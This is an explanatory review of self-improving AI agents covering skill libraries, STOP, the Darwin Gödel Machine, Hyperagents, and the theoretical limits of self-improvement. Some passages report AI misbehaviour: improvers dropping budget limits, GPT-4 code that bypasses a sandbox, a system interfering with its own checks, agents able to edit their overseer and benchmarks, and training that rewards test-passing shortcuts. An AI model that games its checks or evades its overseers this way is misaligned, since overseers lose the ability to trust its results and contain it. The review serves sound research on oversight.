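Someone or something has to control what enters a growing library of skills, and in EvoAgent, an assistant for people who work in foreign trade, the user does. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *EvoAgent*, limit its improvement to the "user state", which consists of a profile of the user, a long-term memory and a set of skills. Because the model weights, the tool code, and the instructions and rules for drafting improvements stay the same, they do not claim recursive self-improvement. EvoAgent might still qualify under the looser meaning, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure how performance changes as the user state grows.

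After a session, a reviewing agent can read the conversation and propose a new skill or a revision, but it can't save either one. The server stores the proposal, shows the user every file it would write, and applies the stored copy if the user confirms, so the agent can't substitute something else after the user has looked. The server also refuses an update if the skill has changed in the meantime, and keeps one previous version so the user can undo the change. In an earlier release, only the user interface enforced the confirmation step.

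The gate does not cover long-term memory, which the reviewing agent can write to without confirmation and which also affects what the agent does later. It is also unclear how well users can judge the skills they are shown. When Huang and colleagues asked a model to pick the more effective of two skills from the text alone, it was right 46% of the time, which is no better than chance. Where the difference in effectiveness was largest, it was right only 16% of the time, because the better-sounding skill was often the worse one. People might do better than a model, but a user who approves a skill because it reads well could easily make the same mistake.

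There is little evidence so far that EvoAgent improves. GPT-5.2 scored about 28% higher with it than without it on 172 questions about foreign trade, but this was a single run in which GPT-5.2 graded its own answers. The model without EvoAgent also received only the final question, while EvoAgent could use earlier conversations. Two other models scored 13% and 15% lower with EvoAgent. The test used an older version, so it did not test the current confirmation step. The project does show that engineers can build such a step and check that it works as intended, which Zhang and colleagues did with 55 automated tests.

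### Practice that changes the weights

An agent can practice without changing its underlying model. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, hundreds of attempts produced a page or two of advice that anyone could read, edit or delete.

Developers can also train an agent on its own attempts. In a 2022 method called STaR, a model works through problems with known answers, and the developers train it on the solutions that reached the right answer. The improved model then attempts the problems again. A newer system, SEAgent, sets itself tasks on a computer and updates its weights through reinforcement learning, which makes behavior that earns a reward more likely. Ren and colleagues describe training as the slower but more stable way to consolidate what an agent has learned, and changes to the harness as faster and easier to reverse.

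Neither kind of practice changes program code, but training changes the same weights that hold the model's values. Suppose the calendar agent attempts 10,000 bug reports and its developer trains it on every attempt that passed the tests. Most passed because the agent fixed the bug, but a few passed because it wrote code that gave the right weekday only for the dates in the tests. The training reinforces both behaviors, so the agent may become a better programmer and also more inclined to take shortcuts, perhaps even in work unrelated to calendars. Gong and colleagues cite studies suggesting that even apparently harmless training can weaken a model's safety behavior. A higher pass rate would not reveal this, so the developer would have to test the agent's conduct separately.

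Training also gives an agent some influence over weights it has no permission to change. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, note that some systems save signals from everyday use for later training. If the calendar agent's developer does this, how the agent handles bug reports today helps shape the next version's weights. The developer still runs the training and can decide not to release the result.

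### Is storing a skill self-modification?

An agent that retrains its own weights and keeps the result has clearly modified itself. A stored skill is harder to classify, because it may contain a script that the agent runs the next time it starts.

There is a good case that storing a skill is not self-modification. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* defines the agent as the model and the program that carries out its actions. Both stay fixed, and the skill is something the agent loads, even if it is executable code. Skills are also portable. Tan and colleagues gave two other models skills that GPT-5.5 had revised, and those models then solved eight or nine more of 52 difficult tasks than they had with their own first drafts of the skills. It would be odd to call a file part of GPT-5.5 if it also works in a competitor's model. An agent that saves a script for setting the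 clock seems to have acquired a tool, as a carpenter does by making a jig.

On the other hand, changing an agent's skills can change how it behaves. Zhang and colleagues write that "skills are not inert text", since loading one in EvoAgent can also activate existing plugins. According to *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026), a loaded skill can influence how an agent plans, which tools it uses, how it edits code and when it stops. Chen and colleagues count skill libraries as part of the harness, and describe changes to the harness as the most concrete way an agent rewrites itself. The code library in *Break It Down, Pass It On* closely resembles a program under revision, because its functions call one another and a new function replaces any old one with the same name. If an agent does most of its work through such functions, replacing them changes most of what it does.

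This reflects an old difficulty in separating code from data. In the 1930s the logician Kurt Gödel used whole numbers to represent both statements and the operations on them. In the programming language Lisp, a program has the same form as the lists it works on. EURISKO, an AI system from the early 1980s, stored its problem-solving rules as Lisp objects, so it could revise its methods by editing what looked like ordinary data. With language models, even a plain sentence such as "run only the fast tests" can function like a line of code.

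Counting every such sentence as code would make the term useless, so it seems better to ask whether the agent or the harness runs the skill. When the agent chooses to load the clock script for a particular task, the harness is unchanged, and storing the script was not self-modification. Saving the same script in a folder whose contents the harness runs automatically, like those that Claude Code protects, would be self-modification. The function library is an intermediate case. By this test it is not self-modification, because the harness stays the same, but that answer becomes less informative as more of the agent's behavior moves into the library.

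The classification also does not determine how dangerous a skill is. An agent can learn an unsafe habit from experience and save it as plain text, which a gate that inspected only executable files would let through.

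## What do agents gain by rewriting their own code?

Saving a skill doesn't change an agent's harness, but an agent that edits its own program can change how its editing tool works, how many attempts it makes at a task, or how it looks for improvements. Since 2023, several research groups have let agents do this, and the agents' benchmark scores have risen, sometimes by a lot. It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from letting the program that makes the improvements change, because a fixed program can also make useful edits to an agent.

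### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the oldest and most permissive of these designs, a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites, once it has proved that the change will help.

The program starts with two components. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other is a proof searcher, which reasons from axioms about the hardware, the program's own initial code, the environment and the goal. The goal takes the form of a utility function, typically the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

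$$u(s, Env) = E_{\mu}\left[\sum_{\tau = time}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

Here *s* is the machine's state, *Env* is the state of its environment, *r(τ)* is the reward at time *τ*, and *T* is the end of the machine's life. *E* averages over the ways the environment might behave.

The searcher generates replacement programs, each paired with a proof. It stops when it finds a valid proof that switching to the replacement now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone. The machine then switches to it.

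The test is stricter than it sounds because leaving the code alone includes continuing to search. Suppose one rewrite would make the machine 10% faster but rule out a second that would double its speed and that a little more searching would find. The first rewrite fails the test because waiting is worth more. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite that passes is the best available, given the axioms, the machine's resources and its initial search strategy. He notes in a short restatement in *2006* (2007) that such a rewrite might even destroy the proof searcher.

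In this design, the machine may overwrite any of its code, including the utility function and the proof searcher. Their only protection is that the current versions must approve any replacement. The machine could swap its goal for an easier one only if the change would raise utility as defined by the current goal. This protection depends on the axioms being accurate, since a valid proof from a false description of the world can still lead the machine to accept a harmful change.

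Researchers have made partial attempts to build a Gödel machine, but no one has built a full one. Schmidhuber himself described some of its limits. By Gödel's theorem, any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to pass over some useful changes. Because its time and memory are limited, it also misses any change whose proof takes too long to find.

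The practical obstacle is more serious. Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) that, without restrictive assumptions, it is impossible in practice to prove that a change to an AI system will help. A testing tool that helps one agent may confuse another. To prove that a new search tool would help the calendar agent fix more bugs, the axioms would have to describe how the language model will respond to the tool and which bugs users will report. Nobody has such axioms, and a faster proof searcher would not supply them.

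*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) says that a feasible Gödel machine "remained elusive until the advent of powerful LLM agents". But the agents that followed test their changes without proving that they help, so they lack Schmidhuber's guarantee. A change that does well on the test may still do harm elsewhere.

### STOP: an improver that improves itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program called an improver. It takes a scoring function and a draft solution to some problem, asks a language model for several better drafts, and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is itself a program, it can also take its own code as the draft:

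$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L)$$

In this equation, *I* is the improver, *t* is the round and *L* is the language model. The scoring function *û* rates an improver by the average score of its solutions to ordinary problems.

The main test problem used strings of ten binary digits. Each string had a label that depended on whether certain secret positions held an odd or even number of ones, and some labels were wrong. A solution had to predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4 as the model, the original improver scored about 61%, and the average score over five runs rose across the first three rounds of self-improvement. A hand-written program that kept building on its best draft scored 64.2%.

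Zelikman and colleagues then compared one of the better improvers produced by four rounds with the original on five other problems. The new improver scored higher on all five. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on a logic problem called 3-SAT and from 58.7% to 74.2% on a problem about dividing networks, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem about assigning facilities to locations. The new improver had never seen these problems, so it had become better at improving programs in general, although a typical run would presumably have produced a weaker one.

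With GPT-3.5, a weaker model, self-improvement lowered the average score, and only 12% of runs achieved a gain of at least 3%. GPT-3.5 often suggested sensible ideas but implemented them badly, so the next round started from a damaged improver.

Zelikman and colleagues don't consider STOP full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changes. In their experiments, they first wrote budget instructions into the improver's editable code, but later versions often left them out for the sake of "simplification". When nothing enforced the budgets, programs that ignored them scored better, so the improver selected those programs. In a separate test of 10,000 proposed improvements, GPT-4 wrote code that appeared to bypass the sandbox 0.42% of the time, and adding a warning did not reduce the rate.

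### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

STOP rewrote a program of a few dozen lines. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) gave a complete coding agent access to its whole codebase, including its tools, its prompts and the helper agents it delegated work to. The language models, mainly Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same.

The system keeps an archive of every version of the agent with its results. In each round, the best version so far studies the archive, picks an improvement and implements it. The new version then attempts the benchmarks and joins the archive. "Best" means the highest utility, which combines the benchmark score *p* with cost in dollars and time in seconds:

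$$\text{utility} = 0.5\,p + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{\text{cost}}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{\text{time}}{300}\right)\right)$$

Running out of time halves the agent's utility. An agent that solves a task in two minutes for two dollars gets 0.85. One that gives up immediately, at no cost, gets 0.5, the same as one that solves the task in just under five minutes for ten dollars. This measure heavily rewards speed and low cost, and many of the agent's early changes made it faster and cheaper.

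The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, on which the agent succeeds if its fix passes the project's tests. Robeyns and colleagues report that the score on 50 of these tasks rose from 17% to 53%, the best result of 15 rounds. It fell from 44% to 27% in round 13, just before the peak, and was 51% in the last round. With only 50 tasks, chance alone can easily move a score by seven points, so small differences between rounds mean little, but the overall rise is too large to be luck.

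Part of the rise came from removing the original agent's handicaps. It could change a file only by overwriting the whole file, and it had five minutes for each task. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that the time limit probably lowered the starting score. The agent soon wrote itself better editing tools, and later a tool for finding where a piece of code is defined.

Gains were smaller where the model already did well without help. The agent's score on a set of competitive programming problems rose from 65% to 71%. In a separate run on difficult mathematics and science questions, the agent's changes made little difference. OpenAI's o3-mini, which the agent could consult, scored 87% on the mathematics questions and 79% on the science questions by itself, while the agent averaged 76%. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the added reasoning steps interrupted the model's own reasoning.

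Their main results show that an agent can improve its own code, but not that it helps to have the *improved* agent make the next improvement, because they include no run in which the original agent made all the changes.

The agent started with an overseer, a second model that checked every 30 seconds whether the agent was stuck or off task, and that could cancel its work. The agent could also edit the overseer's code, along with everything else in the codebase, including two of the four benchmarks.

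### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine also keeps an archive of coding agents that rewrite themselves, but it doesn't always build on the best one. It chooses parents at random, with weights that favor agents that score well and have few offspring. For an agent with score *α* and *n* working offspring, the weight is

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n}$$

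An agent that scores 50% and has four offspring gets a selection weight of 0.10. An agent that scores 30% and has no offspring gets 0.12, which makes it slightly more likely to be the next parent. This can keep the system from staying stuck, since a change that lowers the score may make a better one possible later. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench scored lower than their parents.

In each round, OpenAI's o1 model reads the records of a task that the parent agent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent writes this change into a copy of its own code. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. The most promising agents attempt 200 in all. Any agent that still runs and can edit code enters the archive, whatever its score.

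After 80 rounds, the best agent had improved from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score on 50 tasks rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. Over the full Polyglot benchmark the rise was smaller, from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues also ran three restricted versions:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
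| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The system in the fourth row, which had a fixed improver, achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot, about three-fifths of the improvement on each. Removing the archive reduced the gains far more than keeping the improver fixed.

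The remaining two-fifths is some evidence that self-rewriting helps, but the two versions had unequal budgets. The full system's run on SWE-bench took two weeks and cost about 22,000 dollars, compared with about 10,000 for the version with the fixed improver, and it is unclear how that version would have done with the extra money. A more direct sign is that self-modified agents were less likely to produce broken ones. Of the agents that the full system produced, 51.3% could still edit code, compared with 32.5% under the fixed improver.

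The changes were ordinary engineering. The system added tools for viewing part of a file and replacing a single passage, and a procedure for making several attempts at a task and having a model choose among them. Some of these changes also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. On Polyglot, however, the evolved agent led the starting agent by little more than one point when either of two Claude models was substituted.

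Zhang and colleagues gave o1 the benchmark's hidden tests when it proposed improvements. They inspected the changes by hand and found no sign that the agents had stored the answers. In a separate experiment, however, the system interfered with one of its own checks.

The scores are now out of date. According to *The End of Code Review* (2026), the best agents passed 50% on SWE-bench Verified by late 2024 and 70% by late 2025. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent started from about 20% because their designers chose simple harnesses or tight limits, and they improved to roughly the level that other agents had already reached through human engineering. The comparisons between versions remain more informative, because every version within an experiment used the same models.

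Later work has also changed which agents serve as parents. Ren and colleagues describe the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of an agent's clade (the agent and its descendants). An agent with a modest score may be a good parent if its descendants do well.

### Hyperagents: an editable improver against a fixed one

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents could not change one part of the improver, the human-written instructions that o1 followed to turn a failed task into a proposal. The design also relied on the coincidence that fixing bugs and rewriting an agent are both programming. An agent that became better at reviewing papers would not thereby become better at changing its own code.

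Some of the same researchers removed both restrictions in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which puts the agent that does the task and the agent that makes improvements into one program. The improving agent may edit all of that program. It starts with a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the codebase, and it has access to past results and the number of rounds remaining.

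They tested this on two jobs outside programming. In the first, the agent read a research paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In the second, it wrote reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated four-legged robot as it learns to move. The agents practiced on rewards for walking forward, but in the final test they had to write one that would get the robot's body as high as possible, which calls for jumping. Each version ran five times for 100 rounds. The table gives median scores on tasks the agents had not seen.

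| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Editable improver | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Fixed improver, as first written | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Editable improver without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, unchanged | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, with instructions that people adapted to the job | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The editable improver did significantly better than the fixed one on both jobs. But the zeros for paper review are misleading, because random guessing would be right about half the time. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and in most runs the fixed improver never corrected this. The gap between 0.0 and 0.710 therefore partly measures whether an improver corrected the format. The robot reward scores are less affected, though many of the starting agent's formulas failed to run.

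The last row is a fairer comparison. In that version, the agents still rewrote their own code, but people had designed the step that analyzes failures and proposes changes. The editable improver had higher medians on both jobs, but neither difference was statistically significant. On the coding benchmark Polyglot, hyperagents rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, which is no better than the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30.7%. An editable improver therefore seems to match one that people have tailored to the job, and to save them that work, but it has not clearly outperformed it.

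A further experiment separated the improver from the agent it improves. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robot rewards and moved them to a new job, grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. They then *froze* the improver and let it produce new grading agents for 50 rounds. The original improver achieved a median gain of 0.0, and the evolved one achieved 0.630. When they transferred only the evolved improver, without the agent that did the task, the gain was still 0.620. Transferring only the task agent gave 0.100. (The graders also started from zero because of a formatting failure.)

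This is good evidence that the improver had itself improved in a way that carried over to unfamiliar work. It also suggests that an improver can be useful without continuing to change. In another experiment, the transferred improvers could still rewrite themselves, and their best graders scored a median of 0.640 after 200 rounds, compared with 0.630 after 50 rounds for the frozen improvers. The two experiments weren't designed to be compared directly, but there is little sign that further self-rewriting added much on this task. Hyperagents that started from scratch reached 0.610 after 200 rounds, which was not significantly different from the result for those that started from an evolved hyperagent.

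The improvers had mostly learned to keep good records. One wrote a program that logged each version's scores and calculated whether they were rising. Another kept notes on its experiments, recording that one version judged papers too harshly, that a later one was better balanced but less accurate, and that the next should combine the two. People could have given an improver a score log and a notebook from the start, and an agent could keep such notes without changing its own code. The advantage of making the improver editable was that it discovered the need for these tools by itself.

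Zhang and colleagues write that their results show improvement at both levels, but do not establish that the improvement is unbounded or that it speeds itself up. How far an improver could go if it never changed is a separate question.

### Harnesses that tune themselves

More freedom to rewrite does not always produce a better agent. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides the harness into four editable modules, which manage what the model sees and remembers, control the sequence of steps, carry out actions, and check the work before the agent stops. In experiments on SWE-bench Lite, revising one module at a time under a strict gate worked better than rewriting the whole harness. It also beat a method that revised only the prompts, and it used a fraction of the computation. The advantage held across different models and software projects.

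Before it proposes a change, the system collects failures and looks for patterns, because a single failure may be a random slip. An optimizer that adds a rule after every slip ends up with a long and contradictory set of instructions. The system also has to separate faults in the harness from limits of the model. If the calendar agent identifies the right fix but its editing tool rejects the format, the fault is in the harness. If every tool works and the agent still misunderstands leap years on each attempt, a new harness will probably not help, and the system should leave the code alone.

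The gate accepts a change only if the new code runs and performance on a separate set of tasks does not fall. Shah and Kathrotia find that complete rewrites tend to fit the practice tasks too closely, or to break one module while repairing another. For example, a change to how the agent shortens its history might delete an error message that its checking module needs.

One of the four editable modules, verification, covers only the checks that the agent runs on its own work. The tests that decide the agent's score are separate. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the grading scripts and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox.

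### What the self-rewriting systems leave alone

All of these systems can change how they work, and several can also change how they improve. They have much less access to the components that evaluate and contain them.

| System | What it may edit | Weights | Evaluator | Selection rule | Sandbox and other limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine (theoretical) | All of its software | No separate weights | Editable after a proof | Editable after a proof | The hardware |
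| STOP | The improver program | Fixed | Fixed | Partly editable, since the improver picks the winning draft | Partly in editable code |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Its whole codebase | Fixed | Partly in the agent's codebase | Fixed: highest utility so far | Time limit on tasks; the overseer is editable |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Hyperagents | The agent's code and the improver | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed in the main experiments | Fixed |
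| Shah and Kathrotia's framework | Four harness modules | Fixed | Fixed, in read-only storage | Fixed gate | Fixed; the grading scripts sit outside |

No working system in the table alters its model's weights. Zhang and colleagues would eventually like the Darwin Gödel Machine to rewrite its own training code, but left this out because of the cost and complexity.

Hyperagents went further than the Darwin Gödel Machine by making the improver editable, but the researchers kept the evaluator fixed, partly for safety and partly so they could compare runs. A rise from 20% to 50% is meaningful only if both scores come from the same tests. The researchers also consider the fixed parts a limitation, and in a preliminary experiment they let hyperagents change how the system chooses parent agents.

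A fixed admission test can still be easy to pass. The Darwin Gödel Machine adds to its archive any agent that runs and can still edit code. The researchers monitored and recorded the changes, but nobody had to approve each one, and the benchmarks measured only how well the agents could program.

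## How far can improvement go if the improving process never changes?

In the hyperagent experiments, the frozen improvers ran for only 50 rounds on one kind of task, too short a trial to show where they would have stopped. Evolution and human culture have run far longer, each with an improving process that barely changed. In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated what this history implies for an AI that could also rewrite its own improving process.

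### Evolution, culture and the protected level

In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (2008), Yudkowsky distinguishes the things that get better (the object level) from the process that improves them (the meta level). Before humans, cats and butterflies were at the object level and natural selection was at the meta level. Each adaptation made others possible, so the products grew more elaborate at an increasing pace. The cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection stayed much the same, protected from change by anything it produced. Yudkowsky compares this to a search that jumps from island to island, where good islands tend to lie near better ones, but the searcher's ability to jump doesn't change.

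The improving process has itself changed a few times. Sex altered natural selection by recombining genes, and Yudkowsky thinks rare changes like this began new epochs in which everything went faster. He gives writing and science a similar role in human history, though he considers their effect on the brain shallow. An AI that understood its whole design and could rewrite it would not have to wait for such accidents, because any improvement could help it find the next.

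In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which collects the exchange, Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with bonds. Interest that the owner spends grows in a straight line, while interest that the owner reinvests compounds:

$$y = mt \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = my$$

Here *y* is the return, *m* is the interest rate and *t* is time. At 5% a year, $100 earns $250 over 50 years if the owner spends the interest, and about $1,050 if the owner reinvests it every year.

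Yudkowsky thought that a program could rewrite itself and still stop improving. EURISKO, for example, could revise even the rules it used to revise its rules, but it ran out of improvements. He expected the feedback from self-improvement either to fade or to accelerate rapidly, because a moderate pace would require "exactly the right law of diminishing returns".

Hanson looked for evidence of Yudkowsky's theory in history. If changes at the meta level determine the pace of improvement, the greatest accelerations should coincide with them. The last three accelerations came with the first humans, farming and industry. Yudkowsky's theory implied that the first of these should be by far the largest, but all three seemed to be of similar size. Writing appeared at about the same time as farming, but few people could write, and their writing did little to help farming. Hanson thought it more likely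 that farming began because people had gradually learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. Scientific thinking had likewise appeared many times before industry without much effect. He guessed that industry needed networks of specialists, which only a large and dense economy could support.

Yudkowsky replied that growth was the wrong measure. In his example, a new kind of wolf hunts 20% better but uses 10% more energy. It may replace the old kind, yet the same land will support fewer wolves, so a population count would show a decline even though evolution has produced a better hunter. This is a fair objection to Hanson's test, but Yudkowsky had no alternative measure that others could check against the record. Hanson answered that he hoped Yudkowsky had other data, since otherwise it was hard to see where his confidence came from.

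Hanson's other objection, which doesn't depend on how progress is measured, is that a system that can change its own meta level may not have "anything like the wisdom" to change it usefully. The STOP experiments later provided an example, in which GPT-3.5 could rewrite its improver but on average made it worse.

The debate was mostly about pace, and neither side thought a protected optimizer must soon reach its limit. Yudkowsky himself described human progress from the plow to the computer, made with unchanged brains, as exponential or slightly faster. In his account, what a cat learns is lost when it dies, while people pass their skills on through language and writing. An agent that saves skills while its weights stay fixed can accumulate them in a similar way.

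The comparison with human culture is limited because the human brain was already an unusually good general problem-solver when culture began to build on it. Yudkowsky points out that telling chimpanzees to test their ideas by experiment would not get them far. Farming also multiplied the number of brains at work, by his estimate a hundredfold. How far a fixed process can go therefore depends a good deal on how capable it is at the start and how many copies are running.

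### When do the gains run out?

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, give a more exact account of when improvement levels off. (Their "scaffold" is the harness, and a "checkpoint" is a saved set of weights.) They begin with a score that cannot exceed 1, such as the share of tests that a program passes. If *V*(*z*₀) is the score of the first draft and *η* is the least that the score can be expected to rise in round *t*, then

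$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \eta_t \leq 1 - V(z_0)$$

If the maximum score is 1, an agent that starts at 0.2 can improve by 0.01 a round for at most 80 rounds. If it keeps improving indefinitely, its gains must shrink toward zero. The proof assumes only a maximum score, so it applies whether the agent's updater stays fixed or the agent keeps rewriting it.

The proof does not hold for a measure with no maximum, such as the number of transactions a program handles per second. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues still expect a plateau, though they have not proved it, because the remaining problems get harder and an agent that keeps working against the same tests will eventually overfit them.

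They are more interested in what determines the highest score an agent can reach. Their answer is the set of changes it can make with its current weights and harness. If that set stays fixed, the agent can't score higher than the best result those changes can produce. They compare the agent to a craftsman whose workshop can change but whose hands can't. A sharper tool lets him do more without making his hands more skillful.

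For example, an agent may be stuck because one test fails at random, which hides whether its other edits work. If it writes a small script that isolates the unreliable test, it can check edits in later rounds that it couldn't check before. Its reachable set has then grown, though its weights haven't changed.

From this, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that freezing the weights guarantees an eventual ceiling but not steady behavior on the way there. The conclusion rests on two assumptions that nobody has tested directly. One is that changes to the harness can enlarge the reachable set, which is plausible because engineers have achieved gains by changing only a model's harness. The other is that for any given weights, there is a best result that no harness the model could build would surpass. Even if both are true, the argument gives no way to calculate how high the ceiling is, so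 a frozen model might reach it next month or still be far below it after years of new tools.

Their own measurements show that gains shrink, but not why. When an agent using a Claude Sonnet model repeatedly revised its fixes for 55 software problems, its best score rose by an average of 15.6 percentage points in the first revision, then 6.8, then 2.9. Part of this decline comes from the experiment's design, because a task the agent has already solved can't add to the gains in later rounds. In 401 real programming sessions with AI, the amount of code changed also tended to fall from one saved change to the next. But the same pattern appears in 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools, so it may be typical of editing in general.

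They propose an experiment that could settle the matter but have not run it. Researchers would keep the model fixed and give it progressively better harnesses, starting with no tools, then adding the ability to run tests, then code search, and finally the ability to write and keep tools. They would record the gain in each round and the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in many attempts. If that share did not change, it would mean that these harnesses, at least, do not enlarge the reachable set.

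Some evidence hints that freedom to redesign the improvement process helps only a capable model. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite work by Xue and Yang in which a model designed its own improvement procedure as it went along. A strong model did better this way than with procedures people prescribed, but a medium one did worse, which is broadly consistent with Hanson's remark about wisdom.

### A toy model: a faster improver or a higher ceiling

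Some invented numbers can illustrate the difference between improving faster and being able to go further. They do not describe any real system. Suppose an agent's capability starts at 20 and its ceiling is 100, and that in every round it closes a fifth of the remaining gap. The rule is

$$c_{t+1} = c_t + r\,(m_t - c_t)$$

where *c* is capability, *m* is the ceiling and *r* is the share of the gap that the agent closes. The first round adds 16 points, the next adds 12.8, and after ten rounds the agent has reached about 91.

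If the agent has a better updater, which closes two fifths of the gap each round, it reaches about 99.5. If it instead keeps the original updater but after each round saves a new tool that raises the ceiling by 10, it reaches about 147.

| Rounds completed | Original updater, ceiling of 100 | Better updater, ceiling of 100 | Original updater, ceiling rises by 10 a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
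| 1 | 36 | 52 | 36 |
| 5 | 74 | 94 | 90 |
| 10 | 91 | 99.5 | 147 |
| 20 | 99 | 100 | 250 |

The agent with the better updater is ahead for the first five rounds, so it would do best in a short experiment. After 20 rounds, it leads the agent with the original updater and the same ceiling by less than a point. The agent with the rising ceiling overtakes both, even though it never gets better at closing gaps.

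Giving that agent the better updater as well would bring it to about 175 after ten rounds. In the long run, it would stay about 25 points ahead of the same agent with the original updater, but both would gain only 10 points a round, because a better updater keeps capability closer to the ceiling without making the ceiling rise faster.

Running several agents at once, like using a better updater, often speeds up improvement without raising its ceiling. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove that choosing the best of several agents' answers can reach the best agent's ceiling sooner but cannot exceed it. A new tool may raise the ceiling by making a different kind of edit possible.

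The model leaves out where the extra 10 points come from, which is the hardest part. If each tool after the first raised the ceiling by half as much as the one before, the ceiling would never pass 120. That is closer to what Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues expect under frozen weights. In the model, the updater and the ceiling are also independent, but a better updater might be better at inventing the tools that raise the ceiling. Yudkowsky's argument depends on this kind of feedback.

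### Why unlimited reach is a problem for learning

As an agent's reachable set (the possibilities it can try) grows, the agent becomes more likely to find one that does well on its tests by luck. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, work out when this undermines learning altogether.

One of their examples is a learner that sorts points on a line into two groups by the sign of a polynomial, a formula built from powers of *x*. A polynomial of degree *d*, meaning that its highest power is *d*, can change sign up to *d* times, so by choosing its coefficients the learner can label any *d* + 1 points in every possible way. The largest number of points that a family of rules can label in every possible way is its capacity, or VC dimension.

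Suppose the learner has 20 examples and may raise the degree of its polynomial whenever this improves its fit. At degree 19 it can fit all 20 perfectly, even if the labels came from coin tosses, so a perfect score is no reason to trust its answer on a twenty-first point. No single increase looks like a mistake, because the higher-degree family contains every rule in the lower-degree one and its best fit to the examples is never worse.

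Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying learner keeps a standard guarantee if and only if the total capacity of everything it could reach by modifying itself is finite. The guarantee is that, given enough examples, the learner will very probably come close to the best rule available to it, wherever the examples come from. This guarantee can fail even if each version of the learner is simple. For example, if each version could use only one rule, but successive versions could between them reach any rule at all, the total capacity would be unlimited.

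Like a Gödel machine, the learner adopts a change only after proving that it raises utility. But utility here means an immediate gain on the available evidence, so a change with a correct proof can still give the learner more capacity than its data can support. Wang and colleagues show that capacity will grow without limit if the learner can always find a larger model family that fits the data at least as well, and if its utility rewards capacity for its own sake. Without that reward, unlimited growth is possible but not inevitable.

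The theorem assumes that examples are independent and come from a source that doesn't change. The calendar agent doesn't meet these assumptions, because its edits affect which bugs people report next. The guarantee is also a worst-case one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often do much better on new data than such theory predicts, so a learner without the guarantee may still learn well. A computer with fixed memory can hold only finitely many programs, so the capacity is technically finite, but it would be so large that no realistic amount of data could make the guarantee useful.

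They also describe a rule, called Two-Gate, that keeps a learner within its limits. It admits a change only if the new version stays inside a family of rules whose capacity people have capped in advance, and if its error on separate validation data falls by at least

$$2\varepsilon + \tau$$

Here *ε* is the largest likely gap between a version's measured error and its true error, and *τ* is the real improvement that the rule requires. The rule counts *ε* twice because the old version's measured error may be too high and the new version's too low. If *ε* is one percentage point and *τ* is two, the measured error has to fall by four points, in which case the true error has very probably fallen by at least two.

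This also limits the number of changes. If the learner starts with an error of 30% and the best rule in the capped family has an error of 10%, it can make at most ten such improvements. But the cap can be higher when there is more data, so a learner that keeps getting new examples need not stop there.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues hold that an agent can escape diminishing returns only if its reachable set keeps growing, while Wang and colleagues' result requires the reachable family to stay bounded. The first set contains edits to a program and the second contains rules for prediction, so the theorems do not strictly combine. Still, they suggest that an agent that keeps expanding what it can reach will need more and more evidence to tell whether it is improving.

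### A fixed gate does not require a fixed updater

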